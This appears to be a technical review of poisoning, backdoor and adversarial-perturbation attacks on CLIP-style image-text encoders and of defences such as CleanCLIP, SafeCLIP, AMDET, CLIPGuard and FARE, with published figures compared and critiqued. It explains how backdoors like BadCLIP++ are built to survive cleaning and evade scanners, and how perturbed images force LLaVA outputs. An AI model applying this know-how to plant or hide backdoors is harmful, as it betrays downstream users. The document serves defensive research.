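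Developers who download a finished encoder usually can't scan its training data because the data are private. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they scan the text encoder for hidden triggers instead. In tests on 3,600 backdoored and clean models, the method scored 89.9% on F1, which accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms. It also found features that behave like backdoors in OpenAI's own CLIP, which the team considers unintentional. The scan covers only triggers in text, so it would miss a visual trigger such as a checkerboard in the corner of a picture.

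### Filtering by similarity

Many datasets have already been through a simpler filter, which removes pairs whose picture and caption have a low cosine similarity. LAION describes all 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B as filtered by CLIP. Such a filter should remove crude poison, such as a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball. Pictures are usually much closer to their true description than to a random one, as in the ImageBind tests, so a well-chosen threshold would exclude most false pairs.

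This protection is limited because LAION computed the similarities when it compiled the list, and the buyer of an expired domain replaces the picture afterwards. A downloader would have to run every picture through an encoder to compute the similarities again.

Repeating the filter doesn't solve the problem if the attacker has the encoder's parameters, as anyone does with public CLIP models. An adversarial illusion can match a false caption more closely than ordinary pictures match their true captions. No study covered here tests whether such pictures still poison a new model. Training might connect the false caption with the perturbation instead of the picture, which would make the attack less useful. This may not matter to an attacker who wants a backdoor, because the perturbation only has to get the trigger past the filter.

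A filter can also pass on what its encoder has learned. Westerhoff and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered by OpenAI's CLIP were more easily misled by words written in images. Similarly, a filter whose encoder has learned the birthday-cake backdoor would probably rate those 798 pairs as excellent matches and keep them.

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that show the target and keeps their true captions. Each caption matches its picture, so even a perfect similarity filter would keep the pairs. If the trigger appears with the target often enough, the model may learn to rely on it to recognise the target, and later associate other pictures containing the trigger with the target.

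Clean-label attacks suit the buyer of an expired domain, who can't change the captions. The buyer could pick domains that hosted images with captions mentioning boats, then serve photographs of boats with a small mark in the corner. Carlini and colleagues did not test this, and clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels. A hash check would stop this attack, but a similarity filter would not.

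### What human checking can and can't do

In a dataset with fixed labels, a person can compare each picture with its label, and a dog labelled "basketball" is plainly an error. Web captions are harder to judge because a caption may name the photographer or tell a story about the scene, so a poor match is often harmless. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a pair only if it appears on many different websites, but this would also exclude photographs that exist in only one place.

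But checked labels don't protect a dataset that people download from a list of web addresses. The ten datasets in the 2022 study included three older collections of celebrity faces, each labelled with one person's name. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of between 0.17% and 0.61% of their images, a larger share than in any of the captioned datasets. Two of the three had cryptographic hashes, but almost none of the download programs checked them.

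## Backdoors built to survive cleaning

A developer who downloads a finished encoder can try to remove any backdoor by training the encoder a little further. CleanCLIP (2023) does this, and it cut the success rate of a simple backdoor from 94.6% to 17%. Attackers then designed backdoors that this extra training hardly affects.

### Training the backdoor away

CleanCLIP trains the suspect model further, or fine-tunes it, on image-text pairs that the defender trusts, rather than filtering the original training data. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning with the ordinary contrastive loss left the backdoor almost intact. Trusted pairs don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't correct what the model has learned about it.

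They therefore added a second loss, which never compares an image with a text. For each picture the program makes an altered copy, and for each caption a slightly reworded one. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the vectors of picture i and its caption, and $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ those of the altered versions. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot\tilde v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot\tilde v_j/\tau}}\right]$$

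The first fraction is the probability that the model picks out the altered copy of picture i from the altered copies of all N pictures. The second is the same for captions. CleanCLIP minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss that CLIP was built on and both weights are normally 1. The added loss ties each vector to the content of its own picture or text, which weakens the link between trigger and caption. The original loss keeps the two encoders aligned.

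For the main test, Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on Conceptual Captions, after poisoning 1,500 of the 3 million pairs with "banana" as the target. They then cleaned each model with 100,000 trusted pairs. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy on ImageNet, both in per cent.

| Trigger | No cleaning | Contrastive loss only | Added loss only | CleanCLIP |
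|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.9 / 19.1 | 99.8 / 18.5 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 10.5 / 18.1 |
| Faint overlay | 99.5 / 18.3 | 99.0 / 17.8 | 0.5 / 11.1 | 9.8 / 18.1 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 99.2 / 18.8 | 98.0 / 17.9 | <0.1 / 12.8 | 0.1 / 18.7 |
| Patch on bananas, with true captions | 83.6 / 19.3 | 70.1 / 18.4 | 0.9 / 13.4 | 11.1 / 19.0 |

When used alone, the added loss removes the backdoor but also cuts the model's accuracy by 30 to 40%, because the image and text encoders drift apart. Using both losses together removes most of the backdoor's effect and preserves most of the accuracy.

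Cleaning changed the vectors as intended. In the model with the faint overlay, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its copy with the trigger rose from about 0.19 to 0.72, compared with 0.80 in a clean model.

The method takes little compute. Ten passes through 100,000 pairs come to 1 million training examples, compared with 192 million for the original training, although each example takes longer because of the altered copies. But the method depends on trustworthy data. When Bansal and colleagues used the same combined loss during the original training on poisoned pairs, three of the four triggers still worked at least 88% of the time.

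It also needs many trusted pairs. The patch still succeeded 53% of the time with 10,000 pairs and 50% of the time with 50,000. When the trusted pairs came from collections other than Conceptual Captions, accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%.

The most realistic test started from OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, planted the backdoor. Cleaning with 250,000 trusted pairs then cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Clean accuracy was 59.6% originally, 58.4% with the backdoor and 57% after cleaning. A 17% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can submit several pictures, since about one in six would work.

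A developer with labelled pictures can do better by fine-tuning only the image encoder. Doing this on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures reduced every backdoor's success rate to 0.2% or less. However, this trains the encoder for one set of categories, and because the text encoder doesn't change with it, the image encoder may no longer match pictures to captions well.

### A trigger that already resembles its target

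An ordinary trigger is an arbitrary pattern, so the model has to learn from scratch to associate the cluster of pictures containing it with "banana", and CleanCLIP breaks up that cluster.

BadCLIP, which Liang, Zhu and colleagues presented in 2024, avoids this weakness. The attacker uses a clean CLIP model to design a trigger that already moves the embeddings of pictures towards those of real pictures and descriptions of bananas. The poisoned training therefore needs to change the model only slightly, and cleaning has little to undo because the trusted data also contain bananas and keep that region of the embedding space in place.

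Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss used for cleaning. One cleaning step of size η changes the backdoor's loss by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\;\le\;-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\lVert g_c\rVert^2$$

where κ limits how sharply the loss surface curves. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the first term is positive and cleaning can weaken the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, a small enough step makes the backdoor slightly stronger. Liang and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the gradients don't oppose each other when the triggered pictures lie close enough to the real examples of the target.

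The result applies to small steps near the poisoned model, so more drastic cleaning might still remove the backdoor. It also assumes that the defender uses the ordinary contrastive loss, without CleanCLIP's addition, so experiments are needed to show whether a backdoor survives CleanCLIP.

Liang and colleagues ran these tests on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, again with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. They tested CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP, a 2024 successor that also trains on captions with altered details. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

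| Attack | No cleaning | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 97.00 | 64.52 | 17.13 | 38.77 |
| Faint overlay | 99.62 | 57.85 | 18.43 | 14.05 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 | 1.61 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 96.32 |

The result for CleanCLIP on the visible patch agrees with the 17% that Bansal and colleagues measured, which suggests that the attackers ran the defence properly. CleanCLIP had almost no effect on BadCLIP. CleanerCLIP stopped BadCLIP but not BadCLIP++. Cleaning also lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points in these tests.

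The same difference appears in search. After cleaning with MSCOCO data, the target ranked first for 0.4% of triggered queries with the visible patch, 58.9% with BadCLIP and 96.6% with BadCLIP++.

### What BadCLIP++ adds

BadCLIP replaces a poisoned picture's caption with a description of the target, so the caption no longer fits the picture. BadCLIP++ instead mixes a phrase about the target into the original caption, which makes the pair look less suspicious. Its trigger resembles a small QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. The attacker also selects pairs that suit the target and designs the trigger so that pictures carrying it cluster more tightly.

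When Liang and colleagues added the mixed captions to BadCLIP, the attack's success rate fell to 63.2% before cleaning and 24.0% after CleanCLIP. Adding the new trigger and the selection of pairs raised these rates to 98.9% and 81.1%. To reach 99.98% after CleanCLIP, the attacker also had to control the training itself and add loss terms that preserve the backdoor.

The full method requires control over training, which someone who publishes a finished model has. For an attacker who can only add false pairs to a dataset, the relevant figure is 81.1%, lower than the older BadCLIP's 89.6%. The newer attack's advantage in that case is that its pairs are harder to find, though the neighbour-distance scan from the previous section still found 68% of them, compared with 73% for BadCLIP and 78% for the visible patch.

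*BadCLIP++* claims in its summary a success rate above 99.9% under nineteen defences, but its own results contradict this. The attack's success rate was 96.32% after CleanerCLIP and, as described below, 0.37% with SafeCLIP.

The two attacks also survive some changes that developers make for reasons other than cleaning the model. Training a linear probe on ImageNet reduced the success rate of the visible patch from 97.0% to 0.2%, but BadCLIP still succeeded 76.0% of the time and BadCLIP++ 87.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, BadCLIP succeeded 8.1% of the time and BadCLIP++ 47.8%, so how well the attacks survive depends on the task.

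In tests with real objects, BadCLIP++ worked 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the visible patch and 0% for BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues attribute BadCLIP++'s success to its black-and-white pattern, which keeps its shape when printed or photographed from an angle.

### Defences during training

A developer who trains an encoder from scratch can try to prevent the false connection from forming. RoCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman introduced in 2023, keeps a random pool of captions and matches images with the most similar captions in that pool. Training then doesn't always pair a poisoned image with the attacker's caption, which makes it harder for the encoder to connect the two.

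The same three researchers followed it with SafeCLIP in 2024, which first trains each encoder on its own kind of data, as CleanCLIP's added loss does. A statistical model then sorts the picture-caption pairs into a safe set and a risky set. Training connects pictures with captions on the safe pairs and applies a different loss to the risky ones.

Two later studies tested these defences. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with RoCLIP on a model trained on 1 million pairs, 150 of them poisoned. Liang and colleagues tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against their own attacks. All results are percentages.

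| Defence | Test | Success without defence | Success with defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 1 million pairs | 78.00 | 0.00 | 9.60 | 6.63 |
| RoCLIP | Visible patch | 97.00 | 91.06 | 58.67 | 57.90 |
| RoCLIP | BadCLIP | 98.81 | 90.13 | 58.60 | 57.91 |
| RoCLIP | BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 97.05 | 58.92 | 57.03 |
| SafeCLIP | Visible patch | 97.00 | 0.11 | 58.67 | 19.25 |
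| SafeCLIP | BadCLIP | 98.81 | 0.12 | 58.60 | 16.34 |
| SafeCLIP | BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 0.37 | 58.92 | 15.21 |

RoCLIP stopped the attack completely in one study and hardly at all in the other, even when the trigger was an ordinary patch. The two studies probably applied it at different stages of training. A model can't reach 58% accuracy from a few hundred thousand pairs, so Liang and colleagues must have started from OpenAI's finished model and applied RoCLIP only during the poisoned fine-tuning. The first row describes training from scratch, which RoCLIP was designed for. There it reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third.

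SafeCLIP blocked every attack, but Liang and colleagues consider its drop in accuracy, to below 20%, too large. This criticism is probably unfair, because the low accuracy likely comes mostly from training on a small dataset. SafeCLIP's model reached 20.9% without any attack, and the undefended models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions reached about 19%. Attacks did lower SafeCLIP's accuracy further, to 15.2% under BadCLIP++.

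Both defences require a full training run on the whole dataset, so they can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. For a company that trains its own encoder, SafeCLIP has the most promising results here. However, Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP++ to survive fine-tuning, not to get its poisoned pairs into SafeCLIP's safe set, and an attack designed to get them in would be a harder test.

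### Defences for a downloaded model

Three newer defences, with very different requirements, are meant for people who have only the finished model. AMDET, Wang and colleagues' scan of the text encoder, looks for a hidden trigger. EftCLIP, from Hossain and colleagues, tries to choose better data for cleaning. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which leaves the model as it is and repairs suspicious pictures before use.

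| Defence | Access to the model | Data | Other requirements | Adaptive attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDET | All parameters of the text encoder | About 4,000 texts | A related model that the defender trusts | One kind |
| EftCLIP | All parameters | 100,000 to 250,000 clean pairs, and pictures with the trigger | A program that finds objects in pictures | No |
| CLIPGuard | Only the vectors it returns | No training data | Programs that outline regions and fill them in | No |

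### Scanning without a list of targets

To find a backdoor in a classifier with fixed labels, defenders can compute, for each label, the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to every picture. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the backdoor's target. A text-image encoder has no fixed list of labels to test, and an attacker can choose any sentence or picture as the target.

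Triggers in text are also hard to search for. A vocabulary of V tokens allows $V^k$ possible triggers of k tokens. CLIP has roughly 49,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{14}$ possible triggers of just three tokens. A defender also cannot change one word gradually into another, as they can with pixel values.

Wang and colleagues found a sign of a backdoor that doesn't depend on the target. The text encoder computes one vector for each token, and in a sentence with a trigger these vectors become unusually alike. For N tokens with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, they measure

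$$\text{Sim}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

which is typically around 0.8 for triggered sentences and lower for ordinary ones. In a clean model, the tokens draw mostly on the marker that opens every text. In a backdoored one they draw on the trigger, whose meaning then drowns out the rest of the sentence.

The scan looks for an artificial token vector that has this effect:

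1. Insert the same adjustable vector near the beginning of each sample text.
2. Use gradients to change it so that the token vectors in each text become alike, and so that the text's overall vector moves away both from its original position and from the one the trusted model gives it.
3. Check on other texts whether the vector nearly always has these effects.
4. Examine the loss around the vector. A planted backdoor tends to lie in a smooth, bowl-shaped region, whereas the backdoor-like features found in clean models lie in irregular ones.

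One scan takes five to six minutes on a consumer graphics card. For CLIP models with a text target, the published precision and recall imply that the scan caught 92% of backdoored models but also flagged 13% of clean ones. If one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, only about 6% of the alarms would be genuine. With SigLIP, the scan raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

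The scan depends on comparison with the trusted model. When Wang and colleagues left out that comparison, the scan found no backdoors. The method therefore suits models fine-tuned from a well-known original. It is much less useful for a new encoder with no trusted model to compare it with, or when the original itself has a backdoor.

AMDET is the only one of the three whose developers tested it against an adaptive attack. The simulated attacker knew about the scan and trained the backdoor with a penalty for similar token vectors. The backdoor still worked at least 97.5% of the time, and the scan found 96 to 97% of the poisoned models. This is useful evidence, but the attacker tried only one penalty, at two strengths, and did not try to disguise the smooth region that the scan's last step looks for.

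AMDET would miss BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ because their triggers are in images. An older scanner, DECREE, searches image encoders for trigger patterns, also without a label list. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it flagged 80% of the models backdoored with a visible patch, 30% of those with BadCLIP, 10% of those with BadCLIP++ and no clean models. These rates seem to come from small numbers of models, but they suggest that DECREE would rarely detect BadCLIP++, the newest attack.

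### Choosing better data for cleaning

EftCLIP tries to find out what a backdoor does before removing it. The suspect model labels the objects in a picture, and a second program without a backdoor checks for each one. If CLIP detects an umbrella that the second program can't find, something else in the picture may have triggered that label. The defender then builds a set of clean pairs with more examples of the affected categories and fine-tunes the model on it, much as in CleanCLIP.

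On the 400-million-pair model with a patch trigger, this lowered attack success from 94.60% to 13.87%, compared with 17.00% for CleanCLIP. Clean accuracy was 58.2%, compared with CleanCLIP's 57.0%. Hossain and colleagues describe the method as efficient because it needs a compact dataset, but they used 250,000 pairs here and 100,000 for the smaller model, as Bansal and colleagues did. The gain therefore comes from the choice of data, and it is small enough that repeating the experiment might not reproduce it.

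The method left the attack with a 12.3% success rate when the trigger was a slight warping of the picture. Bansal and colleagues reached 0.1% with that type of trigger, though on a separately trained model. The extra step didn't help, possibly because a warp has no object or patch for the second program to isolate.

The larger problem is finding the trigger. In the detection tests, Hossain and colleagues put the known trigger on 500 or 1,000 pictures, and the method identified 87 to 90% of them. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such pictures. The method also needs a list of object names for CLIP to choose from, and it can't reveal a target that is missing from the list. Hossain and colleagues did not test it on BadCLIP or on an attacker who knew about it.

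### Repairing pictures at the time of use

A customer who uses an encoder through an API can't retrain it or scan its parameters. CLIPGuard needs only the vectors the encoder returns. It relies on the large effect a small trigger can have on a picture's vector, so removing the trigger should change the vector a lot.

The program divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time and records how far the vector moves. It then outlines the objects and patches in the most sensitive cells. For each such region s, it fills the region in with plausible background to get a repaired picture $\hat x_s$, and computes

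$$\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\rVert+\beta\,\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big[\cos(f(x),g(y_t))-\cos(f(\hat x_s),g(y_t))\big]$$

where f and g are the image and text encoders and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the captions that best match the original picture. The score is high if removing the region moves the picture away from where it was and from the captions it seemed to match. The program keeps the repair if the score exceeds a threshold.

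Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this defence on a Vision Transformer version of CLIP. On STL-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, it reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.23% to 3.34%. It also works against attacks that use written words, since a word on a sticker is a small region of the image too, and lowered their success rate from 95.34% to 4.98%.

In the BadCLIP test, the program also lowered accuracy on clean STL-10 pictures from 88.60% to 81.67%. Removing a real dog from a photograph changes the photograph's vector a lot too, so the program probably removes some objects it should keep. Checking a picture took 0.16 seconds with an 8 by 8 grid on STL-10 and about a second on larger pictures. The grid alone adds 64 queries per picture, which a customer of a commercial API would have to pay for.

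The second set of results is harder to trust than the STL-10 results. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy label it ImageNet but describe a subset with ten easily distinguished categories. An accuracy of 56 to 62% without a defence is surprisingly low for such a subset. Their figures for BadCLIP without a defence, 58.60% accuracy and 98.80% attack success, almost exactly match those that Liang and colleagues report for a different encoder on all 1,000 categories.

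The comparison with CleanCLIP is also uncertain. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe CleanCLIP as blending pictures and pasting parts of one into another, which is not the method Bansal and colleagues published. If they tested the method they describe, their figure of 53.35% for BadCLIP after CleanCLIP is for a different defence. They also poisoned 10% of the training pictures, compared with 0.3% in the BadCLIP++ experiments.

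CLIPGuard's developers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it works. Such an attacker could spread a trigger across the picture, so that covering any one cell has little effect. The developers reported good results against a faint overlay, with an attack success rate of 6.19% on STL-10, but did not test warped pictures or BadCLIP++. Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++ against several earlier detectors that check inputs at the time of use, and these did little better than chance.

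## Encoders trained to resist perturbation, and defences at run time

*Adversarial Illusions* predicted that training an encoder on perturbed pictures would make it much less accurate, but did not test this. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did. On datasets outside the training data, its robust versions of CLIP lost 6 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed pictures. However, they labelled 20 to 46% of attacked pictures correctly, while ordinary CLIP labelled none correctly.

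Adversarial training alternates between finding a perturbation that misleads the current model and adjusting the model's weights so that the perturbation does less harm. With a shared text-image encoder, resistance learned on one set of categories must carry over to captions written after training.

### Two training objectives

The first such method for CLIP was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey, they had noticed that standard adversarial training destroys the match between pictures and texts, so they built the texts into the loss. Let f be the image encoder being trained, g the unchanged text encoder, $x_i$ a picture with the label $y_i$, and $t_k$ the sentence for category k. TeCoA minimises

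$$\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(z),\,g(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(z),\,g(t_k))}}$$

The fraction is the probability of the correct label. The maximum represents the attack, in which PGD searches for the altered picture z that makes this probability as low as possible while keeping every pixel within ε of the original.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. It sums over only the training set's categories, so training can distort the encoder's response to any other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. CLIP scales its vectors to length 1 before comparing them, but many language models built on CLIP take the unscaled vectors, whose lengths the loss does not keep stable.

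Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor texts. With $f_0$ for the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, it minimises

$$\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f(z)-f_0(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The new encoder should give every altered version of a picture the vector that the original model gave the unaltered one. The unaltered picture is one of the candidates for z, so a low loss also means that unaltered pictures keep nearly the same vectors. A system built on CLIP can therefore switch to the new encoder without retraining. An image-search operator might even be able to keep the stored vectors, although any altered pictures already in the collection would have to be re-encoded.

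Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that keeping the vector in place preserves its similarity to every text t:

$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_0(x)\rVert}$$

If a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any text can change by at most 0.1. This guarantee is weak because the similarity scores of the best two captions often differ by 0.04 or less. At a difference of 0.04, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the vector moves by at most 1% of its length. The proof also concerns the vector that CLIP compares with texts, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors, so experiments are needed to show whether the new encoder works in LLaVA.

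### Accuracy with and without an attack

For the main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with both methods. Two passes through the data took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. They ran each method once with ε = 2/255 and once with ε = 4/255, then attacked the resulting models with two strong variants of PGD. The TeCoA figures are for these retrained versions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA used a budget of 1/255 and a two-step attack, and that the later settings work better.

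The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last three columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder (training ε) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
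| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy. Its advantage under attack is much less clear. With training at 4/255, FARE leads TeCoA by 0.5 points against the stronger attack, but nearly all of that lead comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images with two possible labels. FARE scores about 50% there with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%.

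Some tasks also lost much more clean accuracy than the average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE at 4/255 and to 22.5% with TeCoA. On a set of car models, it fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA. Someone who wants to use a robust encoder for satellite images should test it on them first.

These results are for budgets of up to 4/255. Many of the attacks described earlier used 8/255 to 16/255, and the table shows how quickly protection weakens as the budget grows.

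### Inside a text-generating model

Schlarmann and colleagues then replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) without retraining anything else. The table shows the model's caption scores on MSCOCO and its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images.

| Encoder (training ε) | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 2/255 | Answers, 4/255 |
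|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

On clean pictures, FARE stays much closer to the original encoder than TeCoA does, as its objective would suggest. The swap therefore works in practice even though the proof doesn't cover patch vectors. But with FARE at 4/255, accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture, fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects a picture contains.

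Forcing a model to produce a particular output is harder than only spoiling its answer. The team chose six target sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, and tried to make LLaVA produce each of them for 25 pictures. With ordinary CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded at attack strengths of both 2/255 and 4/255. No attempt succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. Against the encoders trained at 2/255, the 4/255 attack succeeded five times for TeCoA and three times for FARE.

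The team ran 10,000 optimisation steps per picture, and found that an attack with only 500 steps was much less successful even on the original model. A defence tested only with the shorter attack would have looked stronger than it was. The result of zero also covers only attempts to make the model produce an exact sentence. At 4/255, the same encoder still lost 60% of its caption score, so an attacker could often make LLaVA describe a picture wrongly, even if they couldn't control the wording.

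Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the robust encoders, so these encoders also protect against attackers who have only the public CLIP model. In a preliminary test, images perturbed by 16/255 to make LLaVA answer harmful requests succeeded on 24 of 40 requests with CLIP and 15 with FARE. With unaltered images, LLaVA answered 12 of the requests with CLIP and 13 with FARE.

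### Training against several descriptions of a class

Later methods are mostly designed to preserve more of what CLIP has learned. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that preserve the original vectors, such as FARE, from those that preserve the original predictions, such as PMG-AFT. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) preserves both, and trains on captioned web pictures instead of labelled ones.

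Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, question the attack used in training, which usually alters a picture to lower its similarity score with a single sentence, such as "A photo of a platypus". They perturbed pictures of six kinds of animal this way, and all of the pictures scored lower on the original sentence. Only 64.8% scored lower on descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". The share was 28.6% when the score also compared separate parts of the picture with the descriptions.

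The other 71.4% were not necessarily labelled correctly, because a picture can move closer to its true description and still be closer to a false one. Using several descriptions also does little to stop an attacker who knows them. The attacker can move the picture away from their average vector, much as the maker of a hub moves a picture towards the average of many queries.

SAFT, a method from Zhang and Huang's team, uses this stronger attack during training. A language model describes each class, and the encoder is trained on pictures perturbed against the five descriptions closest to the class name. The main comparison used a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on thumbnails from 200 categories with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The figures are average percentage accuracies on 15 other datasets. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is stronger than PGD alone.

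| Training method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 23.64 |
| FARE | 58.68 | 17.88 | – |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 28.89 |
| SAFT | 55.27 | 35.35 | 30.06 |

SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, so the difference between their scores comes mainly from the descriptions. SAFT scores 3.85 points higher under PGD but only 1.17 points higher under AutoAttack. Its PGD score varied by about one point between training runs, so the 1.17-point gain is weak evidence that the descriptions help.

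FARE's robust accuracy is also much lower here than in the earlier table, even though the attack budget is half as large. The encoder, training images and training budget all differ. Scores from different studies are therefore not a sound basis for ranking these methods, even when the method names match.

### Naturally misleading pictures

Resistance to small pixel changes doesn't make an encoder more reliable in general. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) tested 22 models, including four versions of FARE and two of TeCoA, on misleading pictures that contain no optimised perturbation.

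One test set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, though people recognise about 90% of them. The other, RTA-100, contains 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The robust CLIP models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP 2, which had no adversarial training, did best overall.

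The result for ImageNet-A is not very surprising, because robust training greatly reduces clean accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, and hard photographs are likely to be affected most. The result for written words is more surprising, because robust encoders are worse at reading text in pictures. However, a sticker changes some pixels by far more than 4/255, and neither training objective includes such changes. If robust training weakens the encoder's recognition of the object more than its response to the word, the word will determine the predicted label more often.

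The groups of models differ in size and design as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It still gives developers good reason to test a robust encoder on written words before adopting it, and perhaps to add one of the defences against them described earlier.

### Making the text encoder robust

An attacker can also alter the text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's idea to the text encoder. Their method, LEAF, minimises

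$$\sum_i\;\max_{d(S',S_i)\le k}\;\lVert g(S')-g_0(S_i)\rVert^2$$

where $g_0$ is the original text encoder, $S_i$ a sentence and d the number of characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Training uses k = 1.

Characters have no gradient to follow, so the program searches by trial:

1. Choose 50 random positions in the sentence and put a space in each in turn.
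2. Keep the position where the space moves the sentence's vector furthest.
3. Try 50 random characters in that position and keep the most harmful one.

Each stage runs on a whole batch at once. An attack on 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an older method that gave almost the same robustness.

Changing one character can change a sentence's meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car", and an encoder should distinguish the two. LEAF therefore rejects changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, training reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 74.7% to 65.5%, presumably because the descriptions of different categories became harder to tell apart.

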